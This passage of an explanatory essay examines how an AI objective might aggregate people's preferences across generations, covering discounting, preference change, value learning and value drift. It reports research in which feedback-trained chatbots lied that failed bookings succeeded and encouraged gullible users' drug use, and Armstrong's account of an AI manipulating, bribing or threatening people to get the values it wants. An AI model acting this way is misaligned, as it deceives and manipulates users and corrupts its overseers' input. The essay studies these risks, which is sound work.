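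Mennen also considered counting only people who had worked on the AI project or supported it. This would reward helpers, but he suspected it would be a terrible way to motivate people and the group should be much broader. He treated the choice as a practical question of which group to propose to get the best results by his own values. Other people asking the same question about their own values will propose different groups.

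### People who might exist

One way to avoid choosing a date is to count everyone who could ever exist. Dai attributed this kind of approach to the economist Robin Hanson, who wanted to count the preferences of past people, future people and people who might have existed but never will. Dai asked whether the AI should then add up every logically possible utility function with equal weight.

An AI can't choose between histories by adding up every possible utility function, because the functions cancel out. For each one there is another with the opposite preferences, and the two add up to the same total for every history. With K, R and E, for example, suppose each of the six possible rankings gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. K comes first in two rankings, second in two and last in two, for a total of 6 points, and R and E also get 6. The AI has no reason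 to choose any of them, and adding more histories doesn't help. Dai agreed, and said he had asked the question only to point out that Hanson's proposal was incomplete.

Another participant replied that the rule was not wrong but could not decide between the options. He would break the tie by creating the people whom existing people would like to exist, and then satisfying the new people's preferences. But this gives control back to existing people, since their wishes determine who else will count.

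The AI could instead weight each possible person by how likely she is to exist. If the AI's own actions affect that probability, it can raise the total by making contented people more likely to exist, as under U. A designer could prevent this by fixing the list of people before the AI starts, using a forecast of who would have lived without it. But once the AI has changed the world, the people born will mostly be different from those on the list.

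Hanson described his view in the thread as "dealism". He thinks of a moral rule as a deal among a group of creatures, and asks how wide the group should be. At one extreme, a dictator imposes whatever he wants, and at the other, the deal covers every creature that has existed or could exist. Hanson suspected that any point in between is unstable. Designers might first leave out possible creatures, then future ones, then animals, then people who don't share Western values, until only they and their friends remained.

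Dai asked why anyone would make a deal with creatures that have nothing to offer. Hanson answered that deals can be lopsided, and that a creature gets weight both for what it can offer and because others with something to offer care about it. People in 2100 can offer nothing to the builders of an AI in 2026, so on this account they get weight only through the concern of people alive now. Hanson started with the widest possible population, but his result for later people is much the same as that of U″. One critic thought this amounted to saying that might is right.

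Counting everyone who has ever lived raises a different problem, because past generations with strong preferences could outvote the living on any social change. A participant in Mennen's thread thought it would probably be fine to include them, because an AI that simulated their thinking would find that they came to reject slavery. This argument relies on a hope about what past people would want after reflection rather than on what they wanted when they were alive.

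One argument for giving more weight to the living is that the AI can only guess what dead and unborn people want. But a separate adjustment for this uncertainty may be unnecessary. If the AI thinks an unborn person is equally likely to want the Moon settled or left alone, and would want either equally strongly, the two possibilities cancel out in the expected total. Her influence grows as the AI becomes more certain about what she will want.

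### A fixed population can still be inconsistent

Mennen wanted a fixed population so that the AI would be consistent over time. Fixing the population isn't enough if people differ in how much they care about the future. A yearly *discount factor* of 0.9 means that a benefit a year away counts 0.9 times as much as the same benefit now, a benefit two years away 0.81 times as much, and so on.

Suppose the AI serves only Lena, whose discount factor is 0.9, and Otto, whose factor is 0.5. It can give them 8 units of something they both enjoy in year 10 or 10 units in year 11. If it gives both people equal weight, it gets these totals:

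| When the AI judges | 8 units in year 10 | 10 units in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 8 × (0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰) = 2.80 | 10 × (0.9¹¹ + 0.5¹¹) = **3.14** |
| Year 10, with equal weights again | 8 × (1 + 1) = **16** | 10 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 14 |

Waiting a year is worthwhile if it multiplies the value of a unit by more than 0.8. Seen from year 0, the delay multiplies it by 0.90, so the AI plans to wait. Seen from year 10, the delay multiplies it by only 0.70, so the AI abandons its plan. Lena would always rather wait and Otto never would, so neither has changed their mind. But in year 0 Otto hardly cares what happens in year 10, so Lena effectively decides, whereas by year 10 he cares as much as she does.

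Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that this problem is very general. Their result covers any smooth rule that gives a group one collective utility function and ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the group does. If people in the group have different discount factors, the rule can be time-consistent only if it follows one person and ignores everyone who differs from that person. The published version (2015) adds that voting methods without a dictator produce cyclic rankings, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A.

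*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports experiments in which subjects chose payments on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects were more impatient about immediate payments than about later ones, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent.

Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that this definition of consistency includes an extra requirement, that the planner judge the future in the same way every year. Without it, a planner can serve several people and still keep to its plans, as long as it multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor every year and never resets the weights. In year 10, Lena's weight is 0.9¹⁰ and Otto's is 0.5¹⁰, which gives her 99.7 per cent of the total, so the AI waits for the 10 units as planned. Millner and Heal add that the laboratory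 subjects made all their choices at one time, so the experiment could not show whether they would have gone back on a plan.

Otto loses almost all of his influence, and Millner and Heal give an example in which such a loss seems fair. Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends most of her share in ten years while Bertha saves. Ada then has less influence over what is left because she has already spent more. A planner who started afresh at 70 would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would think unfair.

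Their second example is a country that finds enough oil to last for generations, whose citizens disagree about how much to leave for those who come later. Here they predict, without endorsing it as an ideal, that each generation will decide afresh, because earlier generations will no longer be there to object. Ada could not complain about her small share at 70 because she had enjoyed the rest, but a citizen born in year 50 has had no such benefit. An AI that still used the weights from year 0 would hold her to an agreement made before she was born.

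*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves a matching result for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. It starts with an agent that has two objectives, play and work. Play is worth 0.5 each time, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
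| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table and plays again, so it ends up following the worst of the four plans.

Pitis shows that, if objectives can have different discount factors, no aggregate that gives weight to every objective and ignores the past can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, Pareto indifference and time consistency. The solution is to let the weights depend on history, as Millner and Heal's do. After one round of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working forever is then worth 2.70 and playing once more first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. The agent has to remember only one extra number for each objective.

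He doesn't think this settles the matter for an AI that serves several generations. A perfectly consistent plan gives the people alive at the start control over everything that follows, and he thinks the present generation shouldn't be bound by its ancestors' preferences. His compromise, *historical discounting*, gradually replaces the old weights with the current generation's. In one simulation, the agent's preferences shift over ten steps towards valuing an occasional break. With full consistency, it plays once and then works forever, which scores 3.200 by its original preferences. When it keeps 90 per cent of the old weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays on every tenth step. This follows its new preferences and still scores 3.105 by the original ones.

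The agent at the start loses little from the compromise because it cares little about the distant future. But Ann cares about what people will value in 2100, and she might not discount that at all, in which case she could lose a great deal by handing control to later people. An AI using historical discounting also keeps some of the motive that Dai identified, since in the simulation it would gain 0.095, by its original preferences, from rewriting itself to be fully consistent.

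Klassen and colleagues suggest judging an AI by its whole record instead of by each decision. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten meals, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred food and multiplies the counts together. If any friend's count is zero, the whole score is zero, so everybody has to get a turn. Applied to generations, this would mean serving different people's values at different times. But a product is not a weighted sum, so an AI using it would give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Taking turns also works only if the first generation leaves the others something to decide.

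A planner can also be consistent if it counts later generations directly. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) proves that such a planner can use one constant discount factor, give weight to every person in every generation, and agree with them whenever they are unanimous. If the horizon is long enough, the planner generally has to be more patient than the people it serves.

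For example, suppose a new generation arrives every year, everyone has Lena's factor of 0.9, and the AI uses 0.95. If the first generation has a weight of 1, its concern for the future gives year 1 a value of 0.9. The AI's factor requires 0.95, so the second generation gets a weight of 0.05. In year 2 the required value is 0.9025. The first generation contributes 0.81 and the second 0.045, which leaves a weight of 0.0475 for the third. Every later generation gets a positive weight in the same way. If the AI used 0.85 instead, the second generation would need a weight of −0.05, so the AI would treat satisfying that generation's preferences as a loss.

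This avoids Jackson and Yariv's result because the AI no longer has to follow a preference shared by everyone alive unless later generations share it too. Given a choice between 10 units now and 10.8 next year, everyone alive would take the 10, since the 10.8 are worth only 9.72 to them. The AI values the 10.8 at 10.26, so it waits, which benefits people who haven't been born. That is a reasonable sacrifice for giving later people real influence over the AI's choices. But the theorem assumes that the later generations are already fixed, and an AI that can choose who will be born would still have the same reason as under U to choose people who are easy to satisfy.

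## Would an AI pursuing the aggregate change what people want?

An AI that counts everyone who will ever exist has a reason to create people who are easy to satisfy. It could also make living people easier to satisfy by changing what they want. Whether an AI has a reason to do this depends on whether it uses the utility function a person has before it acts or the one she has afterwards.

Suppose Nadia wants to be a concert violinist. If the AI helps her practise and otherwise leaves her alone, she will end up in a good amateur orchestra, which scores 5 out of 10 on her utility function. The AI could instead persuade her to prefer listening to recordings, which it can supply without limit. A life of listening to them would score 10 on her new utility function but only 2 on her old one.

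| Utility function used | Leave Nadia alone | Persuade her |
|---|---|---|
| The one she starts with | **5** | 2 |
| The one she ends up with | 5 | **10** |
| Average of the two | 5 | **6** |

Persuasion scores much higher than the alternative by Nadia's final function, but lower by her original one. Averaging the two functions also favours persuasion, even though it looks like a fair compromise between the earlier and later Nadia. Averaging gives each function half the weight, and on these numbers persuasion wins whenever the final function gets more than 37.5 per cent.

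Nadia's old and new functions need a common scale, just as two people's do. If that scale gives a 10 to whatever each function ranks highest, the AI can raise the score by changing her favourite outcome to one that is easy to provide.

Nadia might never regret the change, but that doesn't show it was good for her. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, where he would regret neither choice. If a lack of regret showed which evening was better, each would be better than the other. He suggests also comparing how strong his preferences would be in each case, so that an evening he would be very glad to have chosen counts as better than one he would be mildly glad about. That test alone would favour persuading Nadia.

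She may also object to the AI changing her mind at all, and a utility function over world-histories can include this objection. If the objection lowers her original score for persuasion from 2 to −3, the average falls to 3.5 and the AI leaves her alone. But this protects her only if she objects strongly enough and the AI gives enough weight to her original utility function.

A sum fixed at one date, like Dai's U″, uses only the original functions, so it gives the AI no reason to make Nadia easier to please. But the sum can also represent preferences about what future people value. If enough of the people counted want later generations to keep today's values, as Ann does, the AI will try to shape those generations' values.

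### Creating a desire in order to fulfil it

In Parfit's best-known example of the problem, someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with a drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and the rest of your day will be the same as it is now.

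Most people would refuse the injection, and would keep regretting the addiction if someone forced it on them. But a *summative* theory, Parfit's term for one that adds up all your fulfilled desires and subtracts the unfulfilled ones, implies that the injection benefits you. Suppose fulfilling each morning's craving counts for 10 and each day's regret counts for −2. Even if your original wish not to become an addict counted for −50, the total would be positive by the seventh day.

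Parfit shows that we would go too far if we replied by ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony has an intense desire for the agony to stop, and would much prefer not to have that desire, because then she wouldn't be in pain. If we ignored that desire, we would have to conclude that great pain isn't bad for her.

Parfit favors counting only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. For example, you would rather not become an addict, and once addicted you would rather stop. Those preferences already take the morning cravings into account, so he doesn't count them separately.

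This solves the case of the drug because the addict still wishes he were free of it. A more thorough intervention would change that wish too. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a man who can take a pill that replaces his desires. By assumption, the pill makes him better off on every general measure of subjective well-being, including preference satisfaction, and leaves him with no false beliefs about what he is doing or who his friends are. His later global preferences would endorse the pill, so in his case, as in Nadia's, an appeal to global preferences gives no clear answer unless we say which ones count.

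Parfit was asking what is good for a person, not what an AI should maximise, but his example shows a danger in one way of building the aggregate. If the AI adds up how far people's desires are fulfilled each day, it has a reason to create strong desires that are easy to fulfil. If it instead uses one function per person, defined over whole histories and fixed before the AI acts, the morning cravings add nothing to the score unless the person already wanted a life that contained them.

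### Eight ways to evaluate changes in a person's preferences

Most AI training assumes that a person's preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when preferences change and the AI can influence how they change.

They start from the usual model of an AI that acts over time. At each step the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, and the action affects which state comes next. A *reward function* scores each step, and the AI tries to maximise the total. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for everything about the person that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. The AI's action can change both variables, with probabilities

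T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the next state of the world and of the person. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can get different scores depending on whose evaluation the AI uses. A designer could treat θ as part of s, but would still have to decide which reward function to use.

In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob's present preferences assign −100 to each step at which the AI shows him the theories, even after he believes them. The preferences he would have as a believer assign 100 to each of those steps. If the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, the total score for converting him is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If the AI plans over more than two steps, its best policy is to convert him.

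Carroll and colleagues call a case like Bob's *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They also point out that the numbers could stay the same if we replaced the conspiracy theories with reading lessons that Bob dreads now and would later be glad of. Many people would want the AI to go ahead with the lessons, so we can't tell manipulation from education by the mathematics alone.

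They compare eight objectives that an AI might have in such cases:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in her first preferences or make her miserable later |
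| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had at each moment if the AI had done nothing | Gives up on helping her improve her preferences, and can still favour unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how her preferences develop | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off immediately, and the AI is less capable |
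| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Somebody must choose it, and the AI may still change her preferences away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | Any one of them can veto an improvement |

Systems that recommend videos or articles come close to maximizing real-time reward when they learn from clicks, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove a result about this objective for a person whose reward function can change only once, and to only one alternative. If the alternative allows a higher average reward in the long run, the AI's best policy over a long enough period is to cause the change. Suppose persuading Nadia causes her distress worth −200 points and then adds 5 points a year. The gains offset the distress after 40 years, so an AI that plans as far as 2100 would persuade her.

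Final reward makes influence even easier to justify, because it subtracts nothing for the distress if the later Nadia thinks that distress was worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to RLHF, in which raters evaluate a response after reading it, so a chatbot can score well by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information.

Of the eight objectives, initial reward is the closest to U″. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and if he changes his mind, it will try to change him back. This objective can also lead the AI to change the preferences it is serving. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and the AI could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he will hate it, with a reward of −10 per step. An AI that follows his original ambition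 will turn him into a poet and then keep encouraging him to continue.

Derek could avoid this if his original utility function also included how he would feel about his life as a poet. The functions in this model can't represent this concern directly, because they score states and actions but not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. A utility function over world-histories can score such changes, but it protects Derek only if he cares about his later feelings.

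Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both compare what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. That comparison is manageable for a website that recommends videos, but it is unclear what doing nothing would mean for an AI that affects the whole economy. People who had built such an AI and watched it stand idle for 70 years would probably have different values from people who had never built one.

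Shortening the AI's horizon helps in some cases. An AI that looks only one or two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob. But a recommender system with a short horizon will choose misleading headlines, because they attract clicks now and it ignores the user's later loss of trust. A longer horizon would make it account for that loss. No single horizon removes every reason to influence people, and a very short one isn't much use for an objective meant to cover the next century.

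ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, avoids choosing between a person's possible selves. The AI may follow a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved on one function without scoring lower on another. This rules out persuading Nadia, since her original function rates persuasion at 2 and inaction at 5.

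This test is too strict because the preferences people "could come to have" include ones that only manipulation would produce. Suppose the AI could teach Bob to check his sources. He would be glad to learn, but the conspiracy theorist he might have become would object, so the AI wouldn't be allowed to teach him. Almost no policy would pass, because there are billions of people and each could come to have many different sets of preferences.

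Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. Their examples show that each of the eight objectives can fail, but not that every possible objective must. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of which preferences should count. This is encouraging for an assistant that helps one person with her diet, but less so for an AI that shapes the values of whole generations, since nobody has experience doing that acceptably.

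### When the AI learns its objective from people

So far, we have assumed that the AI knows everyone's utility function. A real AI would have to learn these functions from what people say and do, which would give it another way to raise its score. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an AI that influences how it learns its values so that it ends up with ones it can satisfy more easily.

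The AI in his model has several candidate utility functions and isn't sure which is correct. It chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(w | e, a) × [ Σ u(w) × P(u is correct | w) ]

The first sum is over possible worlds w, and P(w | e, a) is the probability of each world given the AI's evidence e and action a. The second sum adds up the value each candidate function u gives that world, multiplied by the probability that u is correct if w is the real world.

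Armstrong's example borrows from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An AI thinks its purpose is equally likely to be baking cakes or causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which purpose is right before it chooses.

| Version of the problem | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| The AI evaluates its later actions by its present, divided values | 1.0 | **1.5** |
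| It evaluates them by the values that the answer shows to be correct | **2.0** | 1.5 |
| As in the row above, but it already knows the answer will be "cake" | 1.0 | **1.5** |
| It knows the answer will be "cake", and it can bake three cakes or cause one death | **3.0** | 1.5 |

If the AI doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, each worth half a point because it is only half sure that deaths are good. In the first row, it refuses to ask because, by its present values, baking one cake would be a waste when it could cause three deaths. This is a design error, and the formula above corrects it.

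The third row is more worrying because the AI is using the corrected formula. It correctly predicts that its programmer will say "cake", but until it hears the answer, its values remain divided and it can score more by killing. The last row has the opposite problem, because the answer would make the AI's task easier. It will therefore try hard to get the answer, even if that means scoring somewhat lower by its present values.

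Armstrong describes several ways an AI could get the answers it wants from people. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or ask leading questions. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway train from several people towards one, but would not push someone in front of it, so the AI could choose whichever version of a dilemma supports the conclusion it prefers. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. Someone running a worldwide survey on whether later people should keep today's values could use most of these tricks too.

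His first remedy is a condition he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. The AI may expect to learn something, but no action may change the probability it expects, on average, to assign to each utility function. An AI that gives "cake" a probability of 0.5 can ask a question that will raise this to 1 or lower it to 0, as long as it considers both answers equally likely. If it is sure the answer will be "cake", it must give "cake" a probability of 1 now, so it gains nothing by not asking.

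The condition is too weak. Suppose the AI can make either three of one thing or one of the other, where the two things are cakes and deaths, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. It expects to find out before it acts, so its expected score is 1.5. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the right thing is whichever is harder to make, its expected score falls to 1, so it avoids the source. The AI still meets the condition, because cakes and deaths remain equally likely to be the right thing. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to cover probabilities given any fact, such as that cakes are hard to make.

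He also describes an "indifferent" AI that maximises one utility function until an approved change and another afterwards. The AI gains nothing by causing or preventing the change, so it has no reason to manipulate whoever decides.

These conditions stop the AI from deceiving itself about what people value, but they don't stop it from changing what people value. Suppose its goal is to satisfy human values, whatever they are. It could persuade people to want something easier to provide, then ask them what they want. They would answer truthfully, and the AI could satisfy their new values without having changed its own goal.

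The problem of *mutable values* is that an AI with the goal of satisfying human values could also influence what those values are. The AI in Goldstein's paperclip example had a reason to keep its goal, but that kind of reason doesn't prevent an AI from changing what people want, because the goal of satisfying human values stays the same while the values change.

Designers could forbid the crudest methods, such as terrifying people, lying to them or addicting them, because these leave damage that an inspector could recognise. But upbringing, education and entertainment also shape what people want, and there is no neutral way to raise a child that would reveal her true values. An AI that runs schools or answers children's questions will influence them whether or not it tries to. Within the range of influence that people consider acceptable, the goal of satisfying human values doesn't specify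 which values the AI should encourage, so other factors will determine that, including which values are easiest to satisfy.

### What experiments have found

Chatbot developers can train a model on its users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what this might teach a model. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harmful behaviour. Other language models played the users and rated its replies.

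In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drug use and rated it highly if it encouraged them. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot gave this encouragement. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users respond well to it and gave those users gullible or dependent personalities. The chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

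This chatbot exploited desires that its users already had, but another setting is closer to Nadia's case. Users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool failed. They rated it badly if it admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to get better ratings by talking users out of wanting the booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

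In a third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data had little effect on the chatbot that encouraged temptation, even when those examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. Similar behaviour appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models are old now, but the problem isn't specific to them, because any training method that maximises ratings will favour behaviour that earns undeserved high ratings.

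The experiment couldn't test whether the chatbot would change what a real person values, because a language model played the user and had no preferences that last beyond the conversation. When the researchers tried training the chatbot to plan over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and the chatbot didn't behave much more harmfully than it had after training over one or two steps.

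We know much more about whether AI can change real people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

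The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

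The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

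In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. So the AI also changed what people did with real money, though the amounts were small.

Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. An AI that people talk to every day might have a larger or more lasting effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

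Even the lasting part may not be a change in values. Someone who supports a policy after hearing 37 claims about its results may want the same things as before but have new beliefs about how to get them. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a change in either beliefs or values alters θ, but only a change in what the person ultimately wants alters their utility function.

Other studies look more directly at values or at ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research, much of it from 2025 and 2026, in which AI shifted people's voting preferences and moral views, and talked people both into and out of conspiracy theories. They also cite work suggesting that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views even when the chatbot hasn't been told to persuade. That finding matters more for everyday assistants, because their developers may not notice the influence.

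An AI system may be able to persuade people without seeking to change their preferences. In the experiments on policy and donations, the systems argued for a position because the researchers told them to. An assistant that shifts opinions without such instructions may do so only because its answers favour one side. The more specific concern about the aggregate is that an AI might change what people want *because* doing so makes them easier to satisfy. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in a chatbot that talked simulated users out of bookings it couldn't make.

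A direct test would give real people one of two assistants for several months, only one of them trained to maximise their long-run satisfaction, and compare how the two groups' values changed. Williams and colleagues say they didn't train their models on real users because repeatedly deploying and retraining them would have been very expensive and encouraging real people's addictions might have been unethical.

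## Should an objective prevent human values from drifting?

People in 2100 will not want exactly what people want today, even if no AI tries to influence them. *Value drift* is change in what people or a society ultimately value, whatever the cause. An AI with a lasting objective can resist this change, steer it or leave it alone. Which it does depends largely on whose preferences it adds up and when.

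### Four causes of drift

Suppose almost everyone eats meat today and almost nobody does in 2100. This could happen in at least four ways:

- People learn a fact, such as that fish feel pain.
- They reflect, and find they can't justify treating pigs worse than dogs.
- Meat goes out of fashion, or vegetarian families have more children than others.
- A company that sells meat substitutes uses AI to make people disgusted by meat.

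Learning a fact may involve no value drift. If people always cared about pain, the discovery about fish changes what they eat without changing what they ultimately value. Robin Hanson's talk in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* starts from the standard distinction in decision theory between beliefs, which should change as a person learns about the world, and values, which are assumed to stay the same. People who once condemned lending at interest might have approved of it if they had seen how well mortgages work, with no change in their concern for borrowers.

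Telling the two apart is much harder in practice. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases Hanson's debates about AI with the researcher Katja Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Grace suggested that what people value as a means to other things changes a lot, while core values, such as wanting to be happy, have hardly changed. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people don't know which of their values are the core. For example, someone who wants both to make profits and to be liked may not know which is a means to the other.

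He also asked how general the core should be. A music lover might not mind if everyone forgot her favourite song as long as they still liked hip hop. She might not mind losing hip hop if people still liked music, or even losing music if they still enjoyed something difficult and expressive. Hanson saw no principled way to choose among these levels. The choice matters for any AI that has to measure drift, because over the same century it could find complete change in the songs people like and none in their love of music.

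Competition can change a society's values even if no individual's values change. *The Future of Values* points out that even if parents could give their children exactly their own values, values would still drift, because some parents have more children than others. For example, suppose a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population has three children for every two that other people have. If everyone passes on their values perfectly, the group will be a majority after six generations.

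### Changes of mind within two weeks

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how steady people's moral preferences are over a few days. Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six cases appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

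Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three of the five planned sessions, which spanned up to two weeks. The results cover only these 404. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when the case had more trade-offs.

The researchers also trained models to predict people's choices. They compared the 147 participants who were steadiest in both their answers and the decision rule those answers implied with the 153 who were unsteady in both. A model trained on each person's own choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the unsteady group. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together had a gap of only 5 points, but it did worse than the individual models for every group. Errors for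 unsteady participants also tended to grow with time after training.

Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they could not tell from people's choices alone which had happened. Researchers would also have to ask people for their reasons.

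Two weeks of data are very weak evidence of how values change over generations. If people lost 10 per cent of their moral views every week, less than 1 per cent would be left after a year, so most of what the study measured is probably random variation around more stable views. Such variation tends to cancel out across a large population, whereas drift moves the average. The participants were also laypeople deciding imaginary cases, and their answers might have been more or less stable with a real patient's life at stake. The study is still relevant to how preferences should be recorded for an objective fixed at one date. If the AI records each person's preferences only once, it may store the effect of that day's tiredness as a value and act on it for a century.

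### Approval at each step

Suppose, as an illustration, that each generation keeps 95 per cent of its parents' values and approves of its children's. After twenty generations, about 36 per cent of the first generation's values remain (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the first generation would reject any society that shared less than half of its values, it would reject the society that exists after fourteen generations and every later one, even though every generation approved of its children's values.

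Each generation's approval of how its values changed doesn't show whether the whole change was good, because each generation judges by standards that have already shifted. People would also approve of each step if fashion or manipulation had shifted their standards. The impression that history has been moving towards one's own values is no better as evidence, because even random changes would look in hindsight like a path to the values one holds now.

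The first generation's disapproval doesn't settle the question either. Hanson told Mowshowitz that ancient people would dislike that we no longer worship their gods or honour family lineages, that we talk back to authority, and that we put romance before family duty. Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock and, on reflection, endorse most of our values, including the rejection of slavery. Many old customs had practical purposes that no longer apply. If Mowshowitz is right, the Greek's first reaction is a poor guide to what he would think on reflection. But if the Greek changed his mind only after years of living among us, he might have got used to our values without being persuaded by them.

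An aggregate fixed at the start would treat this drift differently from one re-formed in each generation. Suppose the people counted at the start want later societies to share at least half of their values. An AI serving them could achieve this for twenty generations by raising the share of values that each generation keeps from 95 per cent to 96.6 per cent. Hardly anyone would notice the change within one lifetime, but it would prevent the fourteenth generation from becoming the people its parents would have been happy to raise.

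A re-formed aggregate would permit all twenty steps, because the people counted at each step approve of it. This leaves the direction of change to whatever forces are strongest at the time, such as birth rates or advertising, so it is less neutral than it may look.

A fixed aggregate also doesn't necessarily freeze values. It discourages drift only to the extent that the people whose preferences it includes dislike drift. For example, the sum of Ann, Ben and Cy's preferences favoured free revision.

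### Yudkowsky on the fragility of value

Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument for holding on to human values in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He asks us to imagine a mind with nearly all human values but one missing:

- A mind that never got bored might replay a single ideal experience for ever.
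- One that wanted the right feelings, but didn't care what they were about, might feel it was making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither.
- One that cared about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

In each case, losing a single value spoils the whole future.

Yudkowsky also argues that if people lose one of their values, there may be nobody left who wants it back. Human values exist only in human brains, as a result of our particular evolutionary history, so other minds won't arrive at them just by being intelligent. He thinks even people who say they would welcome any future, however strange, are relying on human values. When they picture that future, they imagine curious beings with varied and enjoyable lives, and preferring such beings to a universe full of paperclips is itself a human value.

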